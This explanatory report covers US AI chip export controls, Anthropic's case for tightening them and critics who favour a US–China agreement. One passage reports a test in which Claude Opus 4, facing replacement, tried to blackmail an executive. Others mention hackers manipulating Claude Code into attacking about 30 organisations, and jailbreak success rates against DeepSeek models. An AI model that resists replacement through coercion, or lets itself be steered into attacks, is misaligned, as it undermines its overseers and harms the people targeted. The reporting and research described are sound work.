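# Anthropic's case for stricter chip export controls and the objections of those who want a US–China agreement on AI

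## AI chips, US export controls and the people arguing about them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has publicly called for tighter controls since January 2025. It argues that democracies need to stay ahead in AI, and that being ahead gives them room to develop the technology safely. Some critics of this position share Anthropic's fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They hope for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and think the chip controls make one harder to reach.

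### Chips and compute

A large language model is a very long list of numbers. To produce a single word, a computer multiplies and adds billions of them. Training repeats this process across trillions of words of text, adjusting the numbers to improve the model's predictions. An ordinary processor handles a few operations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with stacks of fast memory next to them to supply them with data. Developers connect tens of thousands of these chips in data centres and call the resulting processing power compute.

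AI models have become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them, a pattern described by "scaling laws". In 2020 a group at OpenAI, including several people who later founded Anthropic, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's "loss", its error in predicting the next piece of text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent. In 2022 a DeepMind team refined this work in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which found that a developer with a fixed compute budget does best to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. Loss is only a proxy for what people care about, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a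 given ability requires. But lower loss has accompanied better performance on real tasks for long enough that developers plan their spending around it, and a government that limits a rival's compute can expect to slow the rival's progress in AI.

### Why so few firms control the supply

Two American companies, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the AI chips on the open market but don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the past year's arguments (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). The fast memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC and the memory makers depend on machines from a few toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron in Japan, ASML in the Netherlands and several American firms. ASML makes scanners that print circuit patterns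 onto silicon wafers, and it is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet scanners the most advanced factories need.

Cost explains part of this concentration. A leading factory costs well over ten billion dollars, and a firm that falls a generation behind loses the orders that would have paid for its next factory. Accumulated know-how explains the rest. ASML and its suppliers worked on extreme ultraviolet light for about two decades before customers could use it in volume. This concentration gives Washington unusual reach, because almost every advanced chip depends on American technology. The United States claims authority over goods made abroad with that technology under its "foreign direct product" rules, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence.

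### How an export control works

Most chip controls require a licence rather than banning exports outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, lists which goods need a licence for which destinations, and exporters must apply for one. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves officials free to approve. The department can change the lists and review policies without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, so the rules have changed quickly.

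BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is around 15,800. A fixed threshold gives manufacturers a reason to build chips that score just below it, and Nvidia has done so more than once.

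For years the rules covered the sale of chips but largely not their rental. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia hardware and let a Chinese company use it over the internet, an arrangement known as remote access. Under BIS guidance, providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this history and one exception: an exporter already needed a licence if a Chinese firm was going to use more than half of a data centre's compute remotely.

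### The rules since 2022

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported training its V3 model on H800s. On 17 October 2023, BIS extended the controls to such chips by dropping the connection-speed test, and it added a measure of performance per area of silicon. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

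By the end of 2024, the stated aims of the controls had widened. New rules that December extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the most ambitious of the export rules, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers and would have extended licensing far beyond China to manage where large concentrations of compute were built. The rule never came into operation, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, but it was not formally rescinded until November 2026.

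In 2025 the dispute moved to the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Its TPP of about 2,400 put it below the 2023 threshold, but its fast memory made it useful for running models rather than training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from the Chinese sales.

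The H200 came next, with more than six times the H20's TPP. On 8 December 2025, after meeting the Chinese president Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump announced he would allow its sale to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). This excludes Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, and the Rubin generation it sells now.

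The conditions were fairly demanding on paper. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The testing requirement also helps explain how the government collects its 25 per cent, since chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States before going on to China and are charged a 25 per cent import tariff on entry. Shipping them to China directly from a third country does not avoid the tariff, because such exports still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). In a BIS release (2026),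 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, argued that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Few H200s reached China at first. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was rationing the chips by issuing its own import licences case by case, and the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Trade then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, the company said that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. By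 then, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them in, according to a Reuters report relayed by Republic World. The effect of US approvals on Chinese compute therefore also depends on the Chinese government, which often turns the chips away.

In June 2026 the US government also applied export controls to Anthropic itself, barring foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone from 12 June until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards.

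### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The newest rule covers rented computing power. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute in total to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That is the output of about 750 H200s, according to a calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and a small fraction of what a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached) needs for training. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so an operator that later starts renting such capacity to a Chinese firm must seek permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS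 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Separately, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports.

The legal basis for this is unclear. BIS had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rented compute, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The bill has not passed. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

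The administration seems to consider the current chip restrictions sufficient. On 21 November, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Congress wants tighter ones, and by 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to sell China fewer chipmaking tools. None of the three was law yet, and H200 sales were still legal case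 by case, although Nvidia was no longer making H200s.

### Anthropic and the coordination advocates

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, as Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* mentions. The company builds frontier models while warning that such models may become extremely dangerous. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explained this position, arguing that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that races between companies or nations could lead them to deploy untrustworthy systems.

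Anthropic's critics here are harder to define because they share an opinion but no single organisation speaks for them. Coordination advocates worry about catastrophic AI risk and believe that an agreement between the United States and China is the best protection against it. They are distinct from opponents of chip controls who mainly want to protect Nvidia's sales, and from people who think the danger is exaggerated.

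The two sides largely agree about the danger. Both fear that developers will build systems more capable than people at most intellectual work, including AI research, before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what their makers intend. Such a system with the wrong aims could act against human interests, and people might be unable to stop it. Both sides also fear misuse, such as by someone who wants help making a biological weapon. In May 2023 Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories included prominent scientists from the West and China.

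Anthropic and advocates of coordination disagree over what to do about China. Anthropic argues that China cannot easily replace advanced chips, so tighter controls lengthen the American lead, meaning the number of months by which the best US models precede equally capable Chinese ones. It says a comfortable lead would give developers in democracies time to work on safety without an authoritarian government overtaking them. Coordination advocates reply that Beijing will see the controls as an attempt to hold China down, hurry to build its own chips and models, and grow warier of any deal. They add that American companies may well use the extra months to make more powerful systems. Much of this disagreement is factual. It concerns whether the controls really keep the United States ahead, whether anyone would use a lead for safety, how much the controls have damaged relations, and whether China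 would bargain more readily when it is behind or when it is level with the United States.

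## Anthropic's argument for stricter controls

Anthropic has argued for tighter chip controls in an op-ed, two essays by its chief executive Dario Amodei, submissions to the government, testimony to Congress and a long policy paper. Put together at their strongest, these texts make the following argument:

1. Developers will probably build "powerful AI" within a few years. Anthropic means systems that match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks.
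2. The first country to have powerful AI will gain a large military and economic advantage. The advantage may last, because AI can help to build better AI.
3. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would use that advantage to repress its own people and dominate other countries. Democratic governments could abuse it too, but voters and courts can restrain them.
4. Building powerful AI takes millions of advanced chips. Better algorithms don't remove the need, because developers put whatever they save into more capable models.
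5. China has the engineers and the electricity, but for several years it won't be able to make enough advanced chips, and smugglers can't bring in millions of them.
6. If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies and officials will feel pressure to skimp on safety. Chinese developers already take less care.

Anthropic concludes that the United States should deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and remote access to them, and should enforce these restrictions more strictly than it does now.

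The argument depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Controls that hold China back for five years matter a great deal if it arrives in 2027, but much less if it arrives in 2040, when China may have its own chip industry. In its texts, Anthropic puts the date between late 2026 and 2028. Anthropic added the point about safety later. In his first two pieces, Amodei argues almost entirely from the balance of power.

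### The op-ed of January 2025

The first of these pieces appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Amodei wrote it with Matt Pottinger, who was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science and engineering. They asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in a data center", an image that recurs in Anthropic's later texts. They argued that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI compound.

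Amodei and Pottinger argued that the controls were working, citing the head of a leading Chinese AI firm who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. They worried that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They wanted data centres in those countries to get the chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. They also wanted the government to track the hardware.

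Sceptics said that countries facing these conditions would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied in their op-ed that Huawei's Ascend chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that no significant cluster of them existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to supply even its home market. They also quoted the chief executive of ASML, who expected the restrictions on chipmaking machines to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end manufacturing.

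### DeepSeek and the essay that followed

Within weeks DeepSeek seemed to have refuted them. It had released V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at about $6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons step by step before answering and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that if China could nearly match American models so cheaply, there was little point in restricting its access to expensive chips. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of the ChinaTalk podcast that he wrote an essay in reply because these people had missed the earlier steps and misunderstood how the field worked.

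Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* starts from three features of AI development. One is the scaling pattern he helped document at OpenAI. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent.

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, which Amodei calls "compute multipliers". A multiplier of two lets a developer reach 40 per cent for $5 million instead of $10 million. Small multipliers of about 1.2 are frequent, and very large ones of about ten appear occasionally. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms made training about 1.68 times more efficient each year, and by 2025 his guess was about four times. Developers use the savings to train better models, so a firm with $100 million to spend still spends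 it.

The case for controls depends on this step. If Chinese and American developers know the same techniques, both benefit, and whoever has more chips stays ahead. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a tenfold saving takes log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years. A developer with a tenth of the compute would therefore reach a given level roughly 20 months after its rival if both sides' budgets stayed constant, and sooner if both budgets were growing.

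Developers also occasionally find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on ever more internet text. In 2024 they began adding a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Spending on this stage was still so low that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. In Amodei's view, R1 appeared at this "crossover point", when several companies could produce comparable models, and this parity would end once the second stage cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

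Amodei then compared V3's price with the trend. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and normal progress over that time should make an equally good model three to four times cheaper. He put V3 about a factor of two lower on the scaling curve, which he thought generous to DeepSeek. With both factors, a model of V3's quality at an eighth of the cost would have been ordinary progress. On his reading, DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, and its costs were on trend at best. He praised its engineering, including its more efficient handling of the "key-value cache", the memory a model keeps of the text so far. He wrote that this was the first time a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected saving.

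The arithmetic is sound, but Amodei supplied the inputs himself. He declined to give the exact cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fourfold rate is his guess.

The $6 million also excludes the cost of research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. Amodei could not confirm this, but he valued such a stock at around $1 billion and guessed that the major American developers had only two to three times as many chips. The reported stock was a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The United States had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Any H800s had probably arrived before they were banned in 2023, and the H20 was still legal, though Amodei thought it should not be. He took the mix as a sign that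 the controls worked, since without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. He argued that smugglers might be able to hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

If DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals, as Amodei wrote, its success shows neither that the controls had failed nor that they had slowed it. Yet *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which Anthropic published three months later, includes the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". Anthropic said there that Chinese developers named chips as their main constraint and needed two to four times as much power for similar results. Amodei's January essay supports a more modest claim about the future, because he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

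Amodei was mainly concerned with future AI that would be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He wrote that it would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having such systems. He did not expect that balance to be stable. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its huge industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies having the technology. They might then use AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could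 keep China from getting millions of chips.

In a footnote he wrote that he didn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI", he wrote, and the aim was to prevent military dominance. He also called DeepSeek's researchers smart and curious people who wanted to make useful technology. But he didn't explain how China would get the benefits without the chips, and the same data centre can serve a hospital or an army. China might be able to buy AI services from American companies, but Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve majority Chinese-owned firms.

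### How the case hardened

In 2025 Anthropic went from defending the controls to proposing specific additions. In a March submission to the White House, responding to a call for ideas on an AI action plan, Anthropic (2025) proposed controlling the H20 and requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, not yet in force, would have let buyers in most countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, and it also asked for more enforcement funding for BIS. Microsoft had argued a week earlier that the Diffusion Rule went too far, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

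In its submission, Anthropic also warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage the export control regime, and it urged the government to help AI companies improve their security. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the product of all the chips that trained it. The thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, but many fewer than its developer needed to create it.

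In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark added the risks of AI itself to the argument when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) said that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" because AI systems could also be misused or do things their makers never intended. He described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China. He also said that models from every major developer behaved similarly. The example therefore shows a general problem, and it supports an American lead only if one shares Clark's confidence in American institutions.

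By December, the question was whether to sell China better chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, six days before Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) conceded that China was ahead in several ways, including adding more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, and having a manufacturing base more than twice as large. But he said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers produced them in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. He called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

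Chhabra therefore asked the government to block sales of any chip in the H200's class. If AI kept improving at its current rate, he said, relaxing the controls would look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He considered controls on chipmaking machines even more important, because finished chips can be stockpiled or smuggled, while a full set of tools is very hard to reproduce. He also wanted to limit Chinese firms' remote use of chips and of American models.

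Chhabra illustrated the danger with a spying campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The case supports his request to restrict access to models, but it has little bearing on chip exports because the hackers used an American model.

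Washington did not follow Chhabra's advice on the H200. As it prepared the sales in January 2026, Amodei called them "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is ‘crazy’*. The comparison shows how serious he thinks the danger is, but it is loose, because an H200, unlike a warhead, has many civilian uses and becomes strategically important only in large numbers.

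Amodei explained the reasoning at more length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month. He wrote that the United States should not sell the CCP any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and called this "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that developers would very likely build powerful AI during those years. He rejected the argument that America wins when the world runs on American technology, comparing it to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

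Amodei thought nuclear weapons might not deter a country with powerful AI, because the AI could learn to find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He argued that defensive AI would work only if it was about as powerful as the attacker's, so the outcome would again depend on who has the compute. Even without a war, he feared that AI could entrench authoritarian rule, with several powers each using it to make their own people unable to resist. He worried about this in democracies too, and wanted an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also wanted close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own.

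### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its fullest statement, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. It opens with the question of why American models are only "at least several months" ahead if chips matter so much and China has so few. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers keep the gap small by getting around the shortage. Some smuggle chips, and some rent them abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do in Southeast Asia. Others rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and so reach similar abilities at a fraction of the cost.

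This account differs from the one Amodei gave in January 2025, when he took no position on distillation and credited DeepSeek's engineers. Smuggling also looks larger than it did then. Federal prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is still below the $10 billion Amodei thought would be hard to hide, but it is one of several alleged schemes.

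Anthropic believes the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they shut off both routes. It then describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects transformative AI.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, Washington has closed the loopholes, and by 2028 the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. Democracies use the time to write the rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer systems, while Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Anthropic says the United States would then have more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance.

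In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules further. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and the Chinese government deploys them faster in the economy and the armed forces. Its hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres in poorer countries and offer cheap, good-enough models. They can export their older chips because smuggled, rented or licensed American ones help meet demand in China.

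Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but it cites one study's estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At Amodei's fourfold rate of progress, that would amount to a lead of about 21 months if budgets stay constant, and less if they grow. The range is therefore plausible if his guess is right and distillation stops.

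The choice of scenarios is more of a problem, because American policy decides the outcome in both. Anthropic describes no future in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or in which the two governments agree to limits while their AI capabilities are close. The darker scenario also weakens the idea that a lead in models decides the competition, because in it China gains ground with slightly inferior models by adopting them faster. Anthropic acknowledges this by listing domestic adoption, global sales and political stability as further fronts of the competition, though it ranks model quality first.

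Anthropic makes three policy requests:

- **Close the loopholes.** The government should act against smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines, with larger enforcement budgets. The November 2026 rule on rented compute has since granted part of this.
- **Stop distillation.** Congress could make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and American developers could share information about them with one another and the government. Fewer chips would help here too, since a developer still needs a minimum of compute to distil effectively.
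- **Export American AI.** The government should promote American chips and models abroad before Chinese suppliers establish themselves.

The paper also contains Anthropic's most direct claim that a lead over China makes AI safer. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster and without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. This mechanism is plausible, and coordination advocates describe it too. But Anthropic offers no example of a company that cut its testing because of a Chinese rival. American developers also race each other, and a longer lead over China would not relieve that pressure.

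### How safe are Chinese models?

The evidence Anthropic does offer is about Chinese developers' current safety practices. It writes that in 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It adds that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1 released in May 2025, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

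Anthropic does not name the 13 labs or whoever counted them. The figure also measures publication, and some Chinese testing never appears under a developer's name. The government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. It has found high risks in Chinese models but mostly anonymizes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Even published results are limited evidence, because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack independent checks, as *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* points out.

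Other evidence still supports Anthropic's view. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though it also calls compliance worldwide "patchy". The article mentions the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab as an exception to the general lack of disclosure, because it published a plan for reducing risks and the results of its tests for frontier dangers.

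The 94 and 8 per cent figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says that R1-0528 "responded to" the requests, while Anthropic writes that it "complied with" them. Anthropic's verb is slightly stronger, because a model could respond without giving a criminal anything useful. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the American models tested were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so the 8 per cent figure doesn't cover Google, Meta or xAI. The 94 per cent figure is for a single Chinese model, which was a year old when Anthropic cited it.

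The finding looks solid for DeepSeek itself, because other testers got similar results. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the original R1 and all 50 worked, while other leading models showed at least partial resistance. Anthropic's own test, which Clark described to Congress, used 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 and still answered about half. For newer Chinese models, Anthropic points to an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, which found the model far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction.

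Weak safeguards may reflect developers' priorities more than their ability. Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Huawei and Zhejiang University have produced a variant called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. DeepSeek also had fewer dangerous capabilities to guard against. Clark put both versions of R1 about six months behind the American frontier on Anthropic's security tests, and in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that DeepSeek did not yet have capabilities that directly threatened national security. Tests on these weaker models can't show whether Chinese developers would take more care with more dangerous ones.

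These refusal tests also cover only misuse, not the danger of systems that pursue their own aims. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that monitors frontier models from both countries, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

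## The objections of those who want a US–China agreement

An AI system that escaped its makers' control would endanger people everywhere, whichever country built it. Advocates of a US–China agreement therefore judge a policy by whether it leads both countries to develop AI more slowly and carefully. Many of them think Anthropic's policy does not, because it alarms Beijing and encourages the race that Anthropic says it fears. They also suspect that American companies, including Anthropic, find the Chinese threat useful. However, some people who want an international halt to advanced AI also support chip controls.

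### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may think it is preparing to attack. If they arm in response, the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and all of them end up less safe though none wanted a fight. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

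Advanced AI could meet both conditions. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the engineers inside are designing drugs or preparing cyberattacks. And if powerful AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, as Amodei fears, the side that struck first would have an advantage.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Current Affairs' reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, criticizes him for never discussing this dilemma. It argues that his hostility to China makes a spiralling arms race more likely, and so creates the danger he wants to avoid. Amodei has called for an "entente" of democracies that would stay ahead of the autocracies in AI. The article says the word recalls the alliances of 1914, which turned a local quarrel into a world war.

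Current Affairs also rejects Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies. A government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten people elsewhere, and Amodei concedes that the Chinese would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. The magazine considers the United States more dangerous abroad than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. The distinction between repressive and aggressive governments is sound, but the magazine applies it selectively, omitting Beijing's threats to take Taiwan by force and Chinese state hacking such as the campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025.

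Amodei's words give Beijing some reason to worry. In January 2025 he wrote that, if China lacked the chips, the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". He says he only wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, but 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* points out that American developers work for the armed forces too, citing OpenAI's partnership with the defence company Anduril as an example. 404 Media also asks why people should have to choose between American and Chinese dominance when Washington could start by stopping its own companies from turning AI into a weapon.

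*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how fear of losing the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, could lead to war. American officials believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage, and officials in Beijing know that Washington thinks this way. Nobody will know exactly how close either country is to AGI. A government that thinks it is losing might therefore hack or bomb the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

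Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, doubts the last step. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a New York Times podcast interview, he said that if American AI were already improving itself, it would be too late to seize TSMC, because the chips would already be running in American data centres. This assumes that Beijing would wait until then, but it might act earlier if it expected the Americans to pull away.

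Amodei replies that a close race is the greater danger. When Schneider asked how his support for export controls fit with his old warnings about racing, he said the two "aren't really opposed", because he worried about a contest between equally matched countries. He has a point, because two equals who both gain by striking first can still frighten each other into war. But an American lead will reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusts Washington not to abuse that lead, and Amodei's prediction that it will last a long time makes such trust harder to build.

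### Whether the race is a choice

An essay in the Cairo Review calls the AI race with China a "self-fulfilling prophecy", while Washington tends to treat it as a fact that policy must accept. According to the essay, researchers first proposed limiting access to compute to keep dangerous AI away from anyone who might misuse it, but around 2021 and 2022 they and American officials came to focus mainly on China. Once each government believes that the other is racing, it may concentrate chips in its one or two best companies and refuse to discuss slowing down. The essay notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and calls it odd that he now wants to win that race, when the danger he described is much closer.

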